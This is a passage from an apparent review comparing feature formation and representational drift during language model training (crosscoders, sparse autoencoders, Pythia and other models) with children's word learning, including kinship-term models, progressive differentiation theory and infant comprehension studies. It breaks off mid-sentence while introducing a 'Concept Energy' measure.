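Ge and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4 to rate the complexity of 100 emergent features from 1 (a single word) to 5 (varied contexts with a common theme), based on the ten passages that activated each feature most. More complex features tended to peak later, with a correlation of 0.31. Complexity therefore accounts for about a tenth of the variation in timing, and with 100 features the true correlation could plausibly lie between about 0.12 and 0.48. Noise in Claude's ratings would make the link look weaker than it is, but a consistent bias could make it look stronger or weaker.

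The team also identified some kinds of features in Pythia-6.9B using fixed rules that don't depend on anyone's judgment of complexity. Features that respond to the preceding token arose between about steps 1,000 and 5,000. Induction features, which respond when a token recurs and help the model repeat what followed it last time, mostly arose between steps 10,000 and 100,000, as did features for specific contexts. Induction features need information about previous tokens, so this order may reflect how features depend on one another more than how complex they are in general.

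Ge's team think the model learns coarse statistics before step 1,000 and distinct features after it. In the early period, the loss falls quickly and the model's predictions approach the unigram and bigram frequencies described earlier. By this account, a model can lower its surprisal a lot before it forms most of the features that researchers would recognise as concepts.

### Which features a model uses for grammar

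A feature can be strongly present at a checkpoint without affecting the model's predictions. In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) therefore measured how much each feature contributes to subject–verb agreement. They used sentence openings such as "The octopi", which should be followed by "have", not "has". Pythia-1B's accuracy rose from chance to over 90% between 128 million and 4 billion training tokens (roughly steps 60 to 1,900). The model learned some easier cases, such as irregular plurals, before cases with a distracting clause between the subject and the verb.

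For an opening $x$, the error score is

$$m(x) = \log p(\text{wrong} \mid x) - \log p(\text{correct} \mid x)$$

A feature's indirect effect (IE) at a checkpoint is how much $m$ rises when researchers set the feature to zero. A positive effect means that the feature was helping the model choose the right verb. Removing every feature in turn would take too long, so Bayazit and colleagues estimated the effects from gradients. To compare two checkpoints, they define the relative indirect effect as

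$$\mathrm{RelIE}_i = \frac{|\mathrm{IE}_i^{c_2}|}{|\mathrm{IE}_i^{c_1}| + |\mathrm{IE}_i^{c_2}|}$$

If removing a feature raises $m$ by 0.5 at the first checkpoint and by 1.5 at the second, its relative indirect effect is 0.75. With three checkpoints, each feature gets three shares that add up to 1. The table gives examples from Pythia-1B.

| What the feature responds to | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion | 286 billion |
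|---|---|---|---|
| The letters "ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| "man", as a word or part of one | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.46 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Nouns formed from verbs, such as "performance" | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Early in training, the model relied more on features for particular tokens or word pieces, and later it relied more on features for grammatical groups. New features of this kind kept appearing between 4 billion and 286 billion tokens, although accuracy had stopped rising. The shares don't show how large an effect is or whether it helped or hurt, so Bayazit and colleagues applied them only to the features with the largest effects. They also labelled the features by hand, which is partly subjective.

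To test the measure, the researchers removed individual features and compared the actual effects at pairs of checkpoints. In one comparison, between 128 million and 1 billion tokens, the correlation with the result was 0.93 for the relative indirect effect and only 0.32 for the relative decoder norm. This gap was much smaller in most other comparisons, and in a few the norm did slightly better.

Ge and colleagues found a similar order for sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are". Features for plural nouns appeared first, followed by features that mark phrases like "near the desk" and where they end. Removing a few dozen features ruined the model's performance on these sentences, and keeping only those features preserved it.

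Some features also become less tied to one language. In BLOOM, a multilingual model, many early features responded to only one language, such as a feature for main verbs in English. Features found at later checkpoints more often responded to several. For example, a feature for "boss" responded to "chief", the Spanish "jefe" and the Portuguese "chefe". Hindi and Arabic shared fewer features with the other languages, and many of the features Hindi shared were for punctuation.

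### When a feature only looks new

A crosscoder can make a feature that was already in a model look new. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, traced this to the sparsity penalty in the crosscoder's training loss. They compared Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, before and after chat training. A standard crosscoder found 3,176 features that seemed to exist only in the chat model, but most of them were also in the original model.

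One cause is that the penalty can shrink a weak feature's vector all the way to zero. The other is that splitting a shared feature in two doesn't increase the penalty. Suppose a concept is equally present in two models, with a feature value of 2 and decoder norms of 1. The penalty for a single shared feature is 2 × (1 + 1) = 4. The penalty for two separate features, each present in only one model, is also 2 × 1 + 2 × 1 = 4. The crosscoder may therefore describe one lasting concept as a feature that disappeared and another that emerged.

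Bayazit and colleagues used the same kind of penalty, so some of their checkpoint-specific features may be artefacts. Their relative indirect effect doesn't solve this, because a feature whose vector has shrunk to zero at some checkpoint can't have an effect there either. The "man" feature could be an example. It matters at 1 billion tokens, hardly at all at 4 billion, and then again at 286 billion, and another feature may have taken its place in between.

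Ge and colleagues' penalty levels off for strong features, which should reduce the shrinking, but it also does nothing to discourage splitting one concept into several features, so only the dictionary's limited size does that. The team found a few cases of splitting, mostly among features that are active very often. For example, three features all respond to long stretches of repeated text, and each exists only during its own part of training. Larger dictionaries split this concept into more features, as we would expect if splitting depends on spare room.

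Minder and colleagues largely removed the problem by dropping the penalty on decoder norms and keeping only the strongest features for each batch of text. The chatbot-only features they then found include alignment-relevant ones for harmful requests and for false statements by the user. They still could not tell whether such a feature was new or an existing one that had begun to respond to different text.

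### From tokens to concepts

*Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) introduces SAE-Track, a method that links ordinary autoencoders in a chain. The method fits an autoencoder to the first checkpoint, uses its weights as the starting point for the autoencoder at the next checkpoint, and so on to the end of training. Because a model changes little between nearby checkpoints, each later autoencoder needs only small adjustments, and an entry can often keep its meaning.

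Researchers distinguish between token-level features, which respond mostly to one token, such as "century", and concept-level features, which respond to many tokens related in meaning. For example, one concept-level feature responds to both "authentication" and the code "getRole()", which relate to checking who a user is and what they may do. Features for different forms of one word, such as "utilize" and "utilized", fall in between.

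In the untrained Pythia-410M, token-level features are already present, and the other features look like noise. Concept-level features form gradually. In Xu and colleagues' examples from steps 5,000 to 11,000, related tokens have begun to group together. By the end of training, both token-level and concept-level features are stable and easy to interpret.

An untrained network gives each token its own list of random numbers, so its representations of passages with "century" have something in common before training begins. These numbers distinguish "century" from other tokens, but they don't link it to "decade". The early token-level features are therefore not a sign that the model has learned words, and the concept-level features are better evidence of learning.

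Xu and colleagues followed 256 randomly chosen features and found three patterns:

- **Maintaining:** a token-level feature keeps responding to the same token.
- **Shifting:** a feature comes to respond to a different token or to a broader concept.
- **Grouping:** a feature that first responds to unrelated text comes to respond to one token or concept.

A token-level feature can also become narrower. One feature at first responded to "firm" in two senses ("hold firm" and "landscape design firm"), but by the end of training its strongest examples were all about companies. This looks a little like a child adjusting a word's meaning, but the autoencoder may instead have reassigned the entry to a different feature. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that features from the untrained network can't be strictly tracked, because they may merge and an autoencoder may choose different features each time,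 and the same caution applies to shifts like this one.

### Whether features form gradually or abruptly

To measure how far a feature has formed, Xu and colleagues take the 25 tokens, each in its own passage, that activate it most at the end of training. They then go back to earlier checkpoints and compute how similar the model's activations for those tokens were:

$$M_i(t) = \bar{S}(A_i^t) - \bar{S}(A_{\text{random}}^t)$$

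Here $A_i^t$ is the set of activations for feature $i$'s tokens at step $t$, $A_{\text{random}}^t$ is the set for randomly chosen tokens, and $\bar{S}$ is the average cosine similarity over all pairs in a set. If the average similarity is 0.60 for the feature's tokens and 0.35 for random ones, the progress measure is 0.25.

Token-level features usually score high from the start. Concept-level features start lower, then rise and level off, mostly smoothly. Some of the rise comes from the method, because the tokens in each set were chosen for activating the same feature at the end of training. Scores can also drop for reasons unrelated to the feature. Early in the training of one small GPT-2 model, nearly all activations became almost identical, so the random tokens were as similar to one another as the chosen ones, and every score fell to around zero.

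The chain of autoencoders could also make formation look smoother than it is, because each one starts with features from the one before. Xu and colleagues tested this by running the chain backwards from the final checkpoint, and got much the same curves. The pattern is therefore unlikely to depend on early autoencoders using up room that later features would need. But the backward chain also passes features from one checkpoint to the next, so the test can't rule out that the chain itself adds some continuity.

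Ge and colleagues, whose method does not use a chain, found both gradual and abrupt features. Some of the abrupt ones may result from one concept being split across several features. For example, the three features for repeated text appear and disappear suddenly, but almost exactly one of them is active at each checkpoint from step 2,000 onwards, so the concept itself is present throughout that period.

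Whether a change looks gradual also depends on how researchers plot it. Xu and colleagues plot training steps on a logarithmic scale. If a feature forms between steps 1,000 and 10,000, that period takes up about a fifth of the axis but only 6% of the training run. Averaging over 25 tokens can also make sudden changes look gradual if they happen at different times for different tokens. Overall, the evidence favours gradual formation for most concept-level features, much of it early in training.

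All of these results come from fairly small models, and they may depend on model size. *Learning to Read Out* finds that some features in the output weights of the Pythia models with 160 million and 1 billion parameters fade early and others emerge late, while nearly all features in the 6.9-billion-parameter model persist. The shares also depend on which checkpoints the crosscoder includes. When the study left out those before step 256, the share of features that fade early in the 1-billion-parameter model fell from 24% to 0.02%.

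### Drift after a feature has formed

A feature's direction can keep changing after its meaning has settled. Xu and colleagues count a feature as formed once it has a clear meaning that it keeps until the end of training. They compared each feature's direction at every checkpoint with its final direction and found that even formed features kept changing direction, and that most directions settled only late in training.

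Bayazit and colleagues saw something similar in OLMo-1B without using a crosscoder or an autoencoder. The model's accuracy on subject–verb agreement mostly levelled off near 33 billion tokens, but its middle-layer activations for the same sentences kept changing up to 3 trillion tokens, through about the last 99% of its training.

The most detailed measurements of drift come from a model trained mainly on program code. In *Representational drift in a code model*, Wilam (2026) tracked 169 elements of the Python language, such as the keyword "for", through two trillion tokens of training. For each element, Wilam recorded the 5% of the model's neurons (single units within its layers) that responded most strongly. Sixteen of the elements determine what must come next at certain points. At those points, the model's surprisal, which is higher when the model gives the actual next token a lower probability,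 mostly stopped falling within the first 4% of training.

The neurons never settled for any of the 169 elements, although Wilam had predicted that they would. Wilam checked that the test could detect settling by adding artificial cases to the data. The test found over 99% of the abrupt cases but would have missed neurons that settled gradually after about 500 billion tokens.

The neurons that responded most to each element changed during training, but the current ones still affected the model's predictions. At the end of training, switching off an element's current neurons raised surprisal by about 0.6 bits more than switching off a random set of the same size. Switching off the neurons that had responded most at 84 billion tokens had no clear effect beyond that of a random set. Only 14% of those neurons were still in the current set. Neurons that left a set often came back later, so Wilam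 suggests that a lasting pool of neurons can represent each element and the model uses different members over time.

This fits with Ge and colleagues' finding that features persist, because a crosscoder identifies a feature by the text that activates it and allows the feature's direction to change. It also shows that a concept can remain readable while its representation changes. The neurons representing the Python elements changed across the three checkpoints Wilam tested, but a linear probe could read the elements at each checkpoint with a median accuracy of at least 99.8%.

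Concepts like harm and fairness don't follow exact rules as Python elements do, so their representations may drift more or less. If they drift in a similar way, developers could still find the concept at every checkpoint, but a monitor tied to particular neurons would gradually stop working. Lowering the learning rate might slow the drift. When OpenCoder's developers did this on a separate branch of the run, the neurons changed more slowly for all 169 elements. But the developers also changed the training data at the same time, so it is unclear which change slowed the drift.

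## How children and networks refine a meaning after first learning it

Children start to say most words long before they use them as adults do. The ages of acquisition in the earlier sections record only when a word enters children's speech, and even an ordinary noun can take years more to mean the same to a child as to an adult. Neural networks also refine their concepts in stages. A mathematical theory of very simple networks predicts that they usually learn broad distinctions before narrow ones, as children often do. The features that researchers find inside language models seem to develop in the opposite order, from single tokens to broader concepts.

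### Words that cover too little or too much

Around their first birthday, some children use a word for fewer things than adults do, which psychologists call underextension. A child may call her own blanket "blanky" but not any other blanket. Before their second birthday, children often make the opposite error, overextension, such as calling any four-legged animal "dog".

*Logical word learning* (Mollica and Piantadosi, 2021) reviews several explanations for errors such as calling a horse "dog". The child may have only part of the concept of a dog, may know the word "horse" but fail to retrieve it in time, or may have no word for horses and pick the nearest one available. If the child reliably points to the dog when someone asks for it, one of the last two explanations is more likely.

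Difficulty retrieving words can't explain errors children make when they only have to understand a word. In *Bigger versus smaller*, Ferry, Corcoran and colleagues (2024) tested 140 children aged three to eight at a museum in Manchester. An experimenter built a row or a stack of four blocks, then asked the child to make one that was bigger, smaller, longer, shorter or taller. Younger children often built something bigger when asked for "smaller" or "shorter". Children learned only gradually that "taller" refers specifically to height. These results fit the psychologist Eve Clark's proposal that children begin with part of a word's meaning and add the rest later.

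But a child's understanding of a word can become less accurate with age. In an earlier study that Ferry and colleagues describe, Maratsos found that younger children correctly considered both height and width when judging which of two things was "big", while children of around five wrongly went by height alone.

Children take years to learn to use even the names of everyday objects as adults do. In *Object naming and later lexical development* (2008), Ameel, Malt and Storms asked Dutch-speaking children aged 5 to 14, and adults, to name common household containers such as bottles. The children's naming gradually became more like the adults' with age. A five-year-old who has said "bottle" for years may still disagree with adults about which containers are bottles. Children cannot learn this just by looking carefully at the objects, because the boundary between bottles and other containers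 is partly a convention of the language.

### From characteristic to defining features

Older children's errors often follow a pattern called the characteristic-to-defining shift, which Keil and Batterman studied. A young child may think that yellow paint and checkered signs, which are characteristic of taxis, make a car a taxi. An older child knows the defining feature, which is that people can hire it.

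Keil and Batterman described people or things to children and asked whether a word applied to each one. For "grandpa", one was a nice old man unrelated to the child, and another was a parent's evil father. Younger children (average age 5 years 7 months) were more likely than older children (average age 9 years 9 months) to accept the nice old man as a grandpa. The older children were more likely to accept the evil father, though some still made mistakes.

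The shift probably depends on how much the learner knows about the particular subject. It doesn't seem to come from a general change in how children think at a certain age, since a child can rely on characteristic features for one word and defining features for another at the same time. Adults also rely more on remembered examples in subjects they know little about.

Probes can make the same mistake as the younger children. A probe for harm that relies on characteristic words such as "poison" would miss a harmful request that doesn't contain them.

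### How a simulated learner acquires "uncle"

Mollica and Piantadosi built a computer model that goes through these stages while learning kinship terms. It treats the meaning of a word as a small program that selects people from a family tree. The building blocks include functions for parents, children, generations and gender, and ways of combining sets of people. For a speaker $X$, the model's final program for "uncle" is

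$$\text{male}(\text{difference}(\text{generation1}(X),\ \text{parent}(X)))$$

This takes everyone in the parents' generation, removes the parents and keeps the men. The model learns from examples, each consisting of a speaker, a word and the person it refers to in a given family tree. It weighs possible programs $h$ by Bayes' rule:

$$P(h \mid D) \propto P(h)\prod_{d \in D} P(d \mid h), \qquad P(d \mid h) = \delta\,\frac{\alpha}{|h|} + \frac{1-\alpha}{|\mathcal{D}|}$$

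$P(h)$ is lower for longer programs, so the model favors simple meanings. $\delta$ is 1 if example $d$ is true under $h$ and 0 otherwise, $|h|$ is the number of different examples $h$ allows, and $|\mathcal{D}|$ is the number of possible examples, true or false. The constant $\alpha$, set at 0.9, is the share of examples the model assumes are reliable. Because $\alpha$ is divided by $|h|$, a program that allows fewer examples gives each of them a higher probability. The model therefore comes to favor narrow meanings that fit the examples.

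If the model's only examples of "uncle" refer to a man called Joey, the best explanation is that the word means Joey. The model then favours particular people over any general rule about 75% of the time, much like the child with the "blanky". Once it has examples of different uncles, it switches to general rules that are too broad and then narrows them.

| Examples of "uncle" | People the model counts as uncles |
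|---|---|
| Up to 5 | Everyone in the parents' generation |
| 14 | The men of that generation |
| About 33 | Nearly the same people as an adult would |
| About 45 | The adult concept, which also works in other families |

A rough calculation shows why the last step takes so long. With the weights that Mollica and Piantadosi give their building blocks, adding "male" to a program divides its starting probability by 26, while adding the part that removes the parents divides it by about 1,760. As an invented example, suppose the parents' generation has twelve people, six of them men, including the learner's father. If we ignore unreliable examples, each true example of an uncle has a probability of 1/12 under "anyone in that generation", 1/6 under "any man in that generation" and 1/5 under the adult meaning.

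Each example therefore doubles the odds of "any man" against "anyone", so five examples outweigh the factor of 26. But each example raises the odds of the adult meaning against "any man" by only a fifth, because the adult meaning excludes just one man in a group of six. It takes about 41 examples to outweigh the factor of 1,760. A learner who hears only correct uses of "uncle" needs many of them to notice that nobody uses the word for the father.

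The model also shows the characteristic-to-defining shift. Mollica and Piantadosi asked four people to draw their family trees and describe their relatives with adjectives, then added these adjectives to the model's building blocks. After three examples of "grandma" from one of these families, the model's best guesses were "outgoing" and "nosy", at 28% probability each. The outgoing relatives included both grandmothers, but also an aunt and a cousin. By the thirteenth example, "parent of a parent" was the most probable meaning at 29%, followed by "female parent of a parent" at 27% and "outgoing" at 22%. The model could use defining features from the start, so the shift can occur without any change in the learner. Simple descriptions fit the first few examples well, and later examples rule them out.

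This shows that the stages could come from ordinary learning, but it's weaker evidence that they do so in children. Mollica and Piantadosi found no records detailed enough to fit the model to, so they could compare its stages with published findings only in general terms. The intermediate meanings also depend on which building blocks the model has. It passes through "everyone in the parents' generation" because generation is a single building block, and a different set would produce different errors.

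English-speaking children may not make that error. In the studies of English that Mollica and Piantadosi review, children did not use kinship words for people of the wrong gender, although children learning some other languages did. English-speaking children have also taken "brother" to mean "boy", which gets the gender right but leaves out the family relation. These findings count against the stage at which children would call an aunt "uncle", unless the children in these studies were too old to show it.

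### The theory of progressive differentiation

Networks trained on simple facts about living things also move from broad distinctions to narrow ones. As the network in Rogers and McClelland's *Semantic Cognition* (2004) learned to predict the properties of animals and plants, its internal representations first separated animals from plants, then birds from fish and trees from flowers, and finally individual species. Rogers and McClelland called this progressive differentiation and argued that children's concepts develop in a similar way.

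*A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) explains why this happens, using a network simple enough to solve exactly. The input $x$ identifies an item, such as a canary, and the network predicts its properties as $\hat{y} = W_2 W_1 x$. The two weight matrices start with very small random numbers. Because the network is linear, a single matrix could compute the same predictions, but having two changes how it learns.

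The theory splits the associations between items and properties into modes, using a standard method called singular value decomposition. Each mode is a distinction between items together with the properties that go with it. For example, one mode may contrast animals with plants, and moving with having roots. Its singular value $s$ measures how much of the data the distinction accounts for. The strength $a$ of that mode in the network's predictions grows as

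$$a(t) = \frac{s\,e^{2st/\tau}}{e^{2st/\tau} - 1 + s/a_0}$$

where $t$ is the number of passes through the data, $a_0$ is the small starting strength, and $\tau$ is a time scale set by the learning rate and the number of examples. This is an S-shaped curve that rises from $a_0$ to $s$, and it satisfies

$$\frac{da}{dt} = \frac{2}{\tau}\,a\,(s-a)$$

Growth is slow at first because it depends on $a$, which starts out tiny. Neither matrix gets much of a learning signal until the other has begun to represent the distinction. While $a$ is small, it grows exponentially at a rate proportional to $s$, so stronger distinctions are learned sooner. The time needed to learn a mode almost completely is about $(\tau/s)\ln(s/a_0)$. In a network with only one matrix, that time is $\tau\ln(s/a_0)$, which depends very little on $s$.

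A small example, adapted from one by Saxe and colleagues, uses a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. All four grow, the animals move and the plants have roots. Each item also has its own property: the canary flies, the salmon swims, the oak has bark and the rose has petals. The table uses the singular values of this set of facts to show how long, in units of $\tau$, each mode takes to get from a strength of 0.01 to within 0.01 of its final value.

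| Mode | Singular value | Two matrices | One matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| What all four share | 2.65 | 2.1 | 5.6 |
| Animal or plant | 1.73 | 3.0 | 5.2 |
| Bird or fish | 1.00 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| Tree or flower | 1.00 | 4.6 | 4.6 |

The distinction between animals and plants is stronger than the one between birds and fish because it involves all four items and the properties shared within each group. A network with two weight matrices learns the stronger distinction much earlier. In a network with one, all the distinctions develop together, and the stronger ones finish slightly later only because they have to reach larger values.

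The theory also predicts temporary errors, which a network with one matrix never makes. Whether a salmon can fly depends on three of the modes. Once fully learned, the mode for what all four items share contributes 0.25 to the prediction, since one item in four flies. The animal–plant mode adds another 0.25, since one animal in two flies, and the bird–fish mode subtracts 0.5, giving the correct total of 0. Because the bird–fish mode develops last, the prediction that salmon fly first rises to about 0.3 and then falls. Saxe and colleagues compare such errors to false beliefs that children hold without being taught them, such as that worms have bones.

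The theory predicts that a network learns stronger distinctions first, and these are not always the broader ones. The broader distinctions are also the stronger ones when the data form a neat hierarchy, as in the example. But if birds and fish differed in enough ways, that distinction could be stronger than the one between animals and plants, and the network would learn it first.

Children usually find names at a middle level, such as "bird", easier to learn than "animal" or "robin". Saxe and colleagues point out that this finding comes from naming tasks with older children and adults, whereas the evidence that children learn broad distinctions first comes largely from infants who can't yet speak. How often people use each word may also affect which names are easier to learn. The broad-to-narrow order is therefore a claim about how children group things, and doesn't imply that they say "animal"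 before "dog".

### Extending the theory to transformers

Language models differ greatly from these networks, so the theory may not apply to them. In *Extending a Mathematical Theory of the Emergence of Knowledge from the Experience*, Jones and McClelland (2025) took what they call preliminary steps toward extending it. They trained a single-layer transformer on 92 three-word sentences, such as "robin can fly", about eight animals and plants.

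The transformer first learned to predict the last word from the middle one alone, so after "can" it predicted words such as "grow" and "move". This resembles the early bigram stage in larger language models. The transformer then began to use the first word as well. Its predictions for plants and animals diverged first, then those for trees and flowers, and then those for individual trees. The probability of "leaves" after "pine has" also rose and then fell. The pine was the only plant in the data without leaves, so this is the same kind of error as the flying salmon.

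Jones and McClelland measured the similarities among the eight words in their transformer and in ten larger pretrained language models, and found an average correlation of 0.73 between the small model and the larger ones. This shows that the small model ended up with realistic similarities among the words, but not that the larger models learned them in the same way. The sentences also came from a hierarchy researchers had designed, and the transformer hardly needed to learn which earlier words to attend to, which is a large part of what real language models learn.

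*Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) analyses a simplified version of next-token training, a setting closer to ordinary text, and finds that distinctions with larger singular values again develop first. A two-layer transformer trained on natural language also separated broad categories, such as animals and plants, before finer ones. This is encouraging for the theory, although the models people use have far more layers.

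### When subject areas appear in Pythia

In *The Birth of Knowledge*, Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025) looked for semantic categories in a much larger model, the 12-billion-parameter Pythia. They fitted a sparse autoencoder with 512 entries to the final checkpoint's activations on about 26,000 exam questions. An AI model named each entry from ten questions that activated it, and the researchers kept the names that passed a check on ten more. They then matched the entries to nine school and university subjects and ran the same autoencoder on 25 checkpoints.

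In the first 1,000 steps, fewer than 3% of the entries became active. The share rose by 19 percentage points at step 5,000 and by 17.5 points between steps 10,000 and 20,000. It then fell by 32 points, rose by 56 points between steps 30,000 and 40,000, and ended training above 99%. Physics, mathematics, economics, law and philosophy showed some activity from the start, while history, biology, chemistry and business showed none until about step 10,000.

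These dates are much later than those from Ge and colleagues' crosscoders, in which most emergent features of two other Pythia models appeared around step 1,000. The method probably explains much of the difference, because Sawmya and colleagues' autoencoder can detect features only in the directions they have at the end of training. A feature that already exists at step 5,000 but points in another direction would look absent. The fall and the later jump could therefore reflect changing directions as much as new knowledge, and Sawmya and colleagues suggest a reorganisation of features as one explanation for the fall.

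The order in which the subjects appear is also uncertain. "Business and Economic Dynamics" is the best-matching entry for both economics, which appears early, and business, which appears late. The difference between the two must therefore come from other entries, some of which match the subjects only loosely. Even with better dates, the study couldn't show whether broad categories come before narrow ones, because it compares subjects such as chemistry and history, neither of which is a subcategory of the other.

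### Whether the two orders conflict

Studies that follow features through training seem to contradict the theory, since they find token-level features before concept-level ones. Xu and colleagues found this order in Pythia, and *How a Bilingual LM Becomes Bilingual* (2025) reports it in a model trained on English and Japanese. In samples of 100 of that model's features per checkpoint, uninterpretable features became steadily rarer, and features for particular tokens gave way to features for related meanings.

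These findings and the theory mostly measure different things. In Saxe and colleagues' network, each item has its own input, so the canary and the salmon are distinct before training begins. The input has a feature for "canary" but none for "animal". An "animal" feature first appears when the network learns to treat the canary and the salmon alike and both differently from the oak. The network's features have then gone from responding to single items to responding to a broader concept, even though the first distinction it learned between groups of items was its broadest.

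Language models also start with a separate input for each token, so they have token-level features from the beginning. The orders would really conflict if narrow concepts, such as birds, regularly formed before the broader concepts that contain them, such as animals. The feature studies don't test this because their term "concept-level" covers both. Ge and colleagues' link between complexity and later peaks doesn't test it either, because a complex feature may not represent a broad concept. *Learning to Read Out* found broad categories of word meaning in Pythia by step 1,000, which fits the theory, but testing the theory also requires knowing when the narrower categories within them formed.

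In the bilingual model, features that responded only to English or only to Japanese were common halfway through training, and features that linked the two languages came later. The theory may explain this order, although it looks like a move from narrow to broad, since the concept of a dog is broader than the meaning of the English word "dog". English and Japanese words seldom occur in the same passage, so the difference between the languages may be among the strongest distinctions in the text. If it is, the theory predicts that the model separates the languages early.

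A direct test would use a fixed hierarchy of common nouns and measure, at each checkpoint, the distance between a model's representations of animals and plants, of birds and fish, and of individual species. It would have to compare words of similar frequency, because frequency strongly affects when models learn words. Researchers could also look for the temporary errors the theory predicts, for example by checking whether the probability of "fly" after "penguins can" rises and then falls.

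Children can also start with a narrow meaning rather than a broad one. The child with the "blanky" starts with a single object, and the simulated learner first applies "uncle" only to Joey, then to everyone in the parents' generation. This early narrow stage resembles the token-level features in language models, but it has a different cause. The learner starts with Joey because that meaning fits the few examples it has, whereas a language model has token-level features before it has seen any text.

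## Whether knowledge forms before it shows in behaviour

Infants seem to understand some words months before they say any, and a language model's activations can contain information that its output doesn't yet show. Judging only by what a learner says or writes will therefore sometimes date the learning too late. But the evidence for earlier knowledge is indirect. In infants it is small differences in where they look, and in models it comes from probes and other internal measurements, which can find information that the model doesn't use.

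### What infants look at when they hear a word

In *At 6–9 months, human infants know the meanings of many common nouns*, Bergelson and Swingley (2012) challenged psychologists' long-held view that infants learn the sounds of their language first and begin to understand words between 9 and 15 months. Each of the 33 infants they tested sat on a parent's lap and saw a picture of a food-related item, such as a banana, and one of a body part, such as hair. The parent named one of the two in a sentence, and an eye tracker recorded where the infant looked between 0.37 and 3.5 seconds after the word began.

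An infant might look at the banana just because bananas are more interesting than hair. Bergelson and Swingley therefore scored infants by taking the share of time they looked at the banana when they heard "banana" and subtracting the share when they heard "hair". Shares of 55% and 47% would give a score of 0.08. An infant who knows neither word should score about zero.

The average score was 0.074, and 26 of the 33 infants scored above zero. Infants aged six and seven months averaged 0.058, so the result wasn't due only to the older infants. In a second test, infants saw a whole scene, such as a table with several foods. They looked at the named item about four percentage points more after hearing the word than before. However, this effect fell just short of statistical significance when Bergelson and Swingley averaged by word instead of by infant.

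The infants' parents had not noticed this knowledge. On a 395-word vocabulary checklist, they most often reported that their child understood none of the words, and no parent reported that their child said any of the tested words.

### Whether understanding starts at six months

Other researchers have had trouble finding the effect at such a young age. Kartushina and Mayor (2019), in *Word knowledge in six- to nine-month-old Norwegian infants?*, ran a similar test on 50 infants, enough for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size. They found no sign of understanding in their planned analysis, but found some at eight to nine months in an exploratory analysis. *No Evidence of Robust Noun-Referent Associations in German-Learning 6- to 14-Month-Olds* reports a failure to find the effect over a wider age range.

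Kartushina and Mayor suggest that the infants in the 2012 study may have used word frequency. In six of the study's eight word pairs, children hear one word much more often than the other, such as "hair" about four times as often as "banana". An infant could score above zero by looking at a familiar thing when it hears a familiar word, without linking that word to that thing. Pairs with a larger difference in frequency showed larger effects, with a correlation of 0.71. With only eight pairs, though, the true correlation could be almost anywhere between 0 and 0.94.

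To test this idea, Kartushina and Mayor sometimes replaced the picture's name with an unrelated word of similar frequency, or with a word that children hear in the same setting. Infants of eight to nine months could not choose a picture from a word's frequency or setting alone, which suggests that they had begun to link words with objects. These links were weak, because the infants recognised a word only when a difference in frequency also helped them.

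Early meanings also seem to be coarse. Kartushina and Mayor cite earlier work in which six-month-olds failed to match the word to the right picture when both pictures came from the same category, such as a book and a ball. An infant who looks at a banana on hearing "banana" may know little about the word except that it has to do with food.

By contrast, Bergelson and Swingley (2015), in *Early word comprehension in infants*, again found understanding at six to nine months, using new words and videos instead of pictures. *Infants who are rarely spoken to nevertheless understand many words* (2024) found a large effect of naming in infants who hear little speech directed at them, and the effect grew with age. There's good evidence that infants understand some words before they speak, but the claim that this begins at six months depends heavily on one research group's work with infants learning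 English.

### Why understanding improves after the first birthday

In the 2012 study, older infants took the same test. Scores hardly changed between 6 and 13 months, then rose substantially at around 14 months. *The Comprehension Boost in Early Word Learning* (Bergelson, 2020) shows a similar rise in six sets of looking data. Parents' checklists instead show steady growth from 8 to 18 months. *Experience Shapes Early Noun Comprehension from 8-18 Months* (Zhu, Amatuni and colleagues, 2025) reports that every two months, infants in its comparison group came to understand about 38 more words and to say about 11 more. Bergelson trusts the looking data more than the checklists because they don't depend on what parents notice.

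The rise doesn't seem to come from parents talking more. Bergelson's team recorded 44 infants at home every month from 6 to 17 months, and the number of nouns the infants heard, the kinds of sentences they heard and how often the named object was present all stayed about the same. Infants could still improve suddenly if they need a certain total number of exposures to learn a word and reach it for many common words at about the same age. Mollica and Piantadosi estimated in 2017 that a word takes about ten effective learning instances, which occur roughly once every two months. Bergelson objects that this account is hard to test until someone defines what makes an instance effective.

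She thinks it more likely that infants become better at learning from the same input. Around their first birthday they get better at sharing attention with other people, remembering objects and finding the boundaries between words. They may also begin to expect a noun after "Where's the". Starting to speak could help too, if it leads children to realise that people use words to refer to things. Zhu and colleagues found that word frequency affected understanding most at 12 and 14 months. This would fit with infants making better use of what they hear at that age, but the study did not test this explanation directly.

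Infants could also improve at the test without knowing the words any better. Bergelson and Swingley suggest that many infants of about 14 months realise that the experiment is a game of finding things. At 9 to 12 months, infants are often restless in the laboratory, which could hide gains in knowledge. If so, some of the jump would come from infants becoming able to show what they already knew.

There may be no jump. In the eye-tracking study of 2,555 children described earlier, accuracy rose smoothly with the logarithm of age, according to the preprint, *Continuous developmental changes in word recognition support language learning across early childhood* (Frank, Marchman and colleagues, 2025). Such a curve rises more between 6 and 13 months than between 13 and 20, the opposite of the pattern in the 2012 study. But only two of the 26 datasets include infants under 12 months, so the study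 provides little evidence about whether a jump occurs at 14 months.

### When the loss is sensitive to a concept

In a language model, researchers can separate four events that a single date of learning would run together:

1. The training loss becomes sensitive to the directions that represent a concept.
2. A probe can read the concept from the activations.
3. The model uses the concept when it computes its output.
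4. The model's behaviour shows the concept, for example through correct answers.

Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, introduced a measure of the first event, which they call Concept Energy. It combines a probe with the gradient of the loss. For each token, the gradient $g$ is a list of numbers showing how the loss would change if each activation in a layer changed slightly. Averaging over $N$ tokens gives the average gradient outer product:

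$$G = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} g_n g_n^{\top}$$

This matrix records the directions in which a small change to the activations would affect the loss most. The probe supplies the directions that represent the concept. A probe that sorts words into $C$ classes gives up to $C-1$ directions, which together form the concept's subspace. If the columns of $U$ are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span this subspace, the share of the squared gradient that falls within it is

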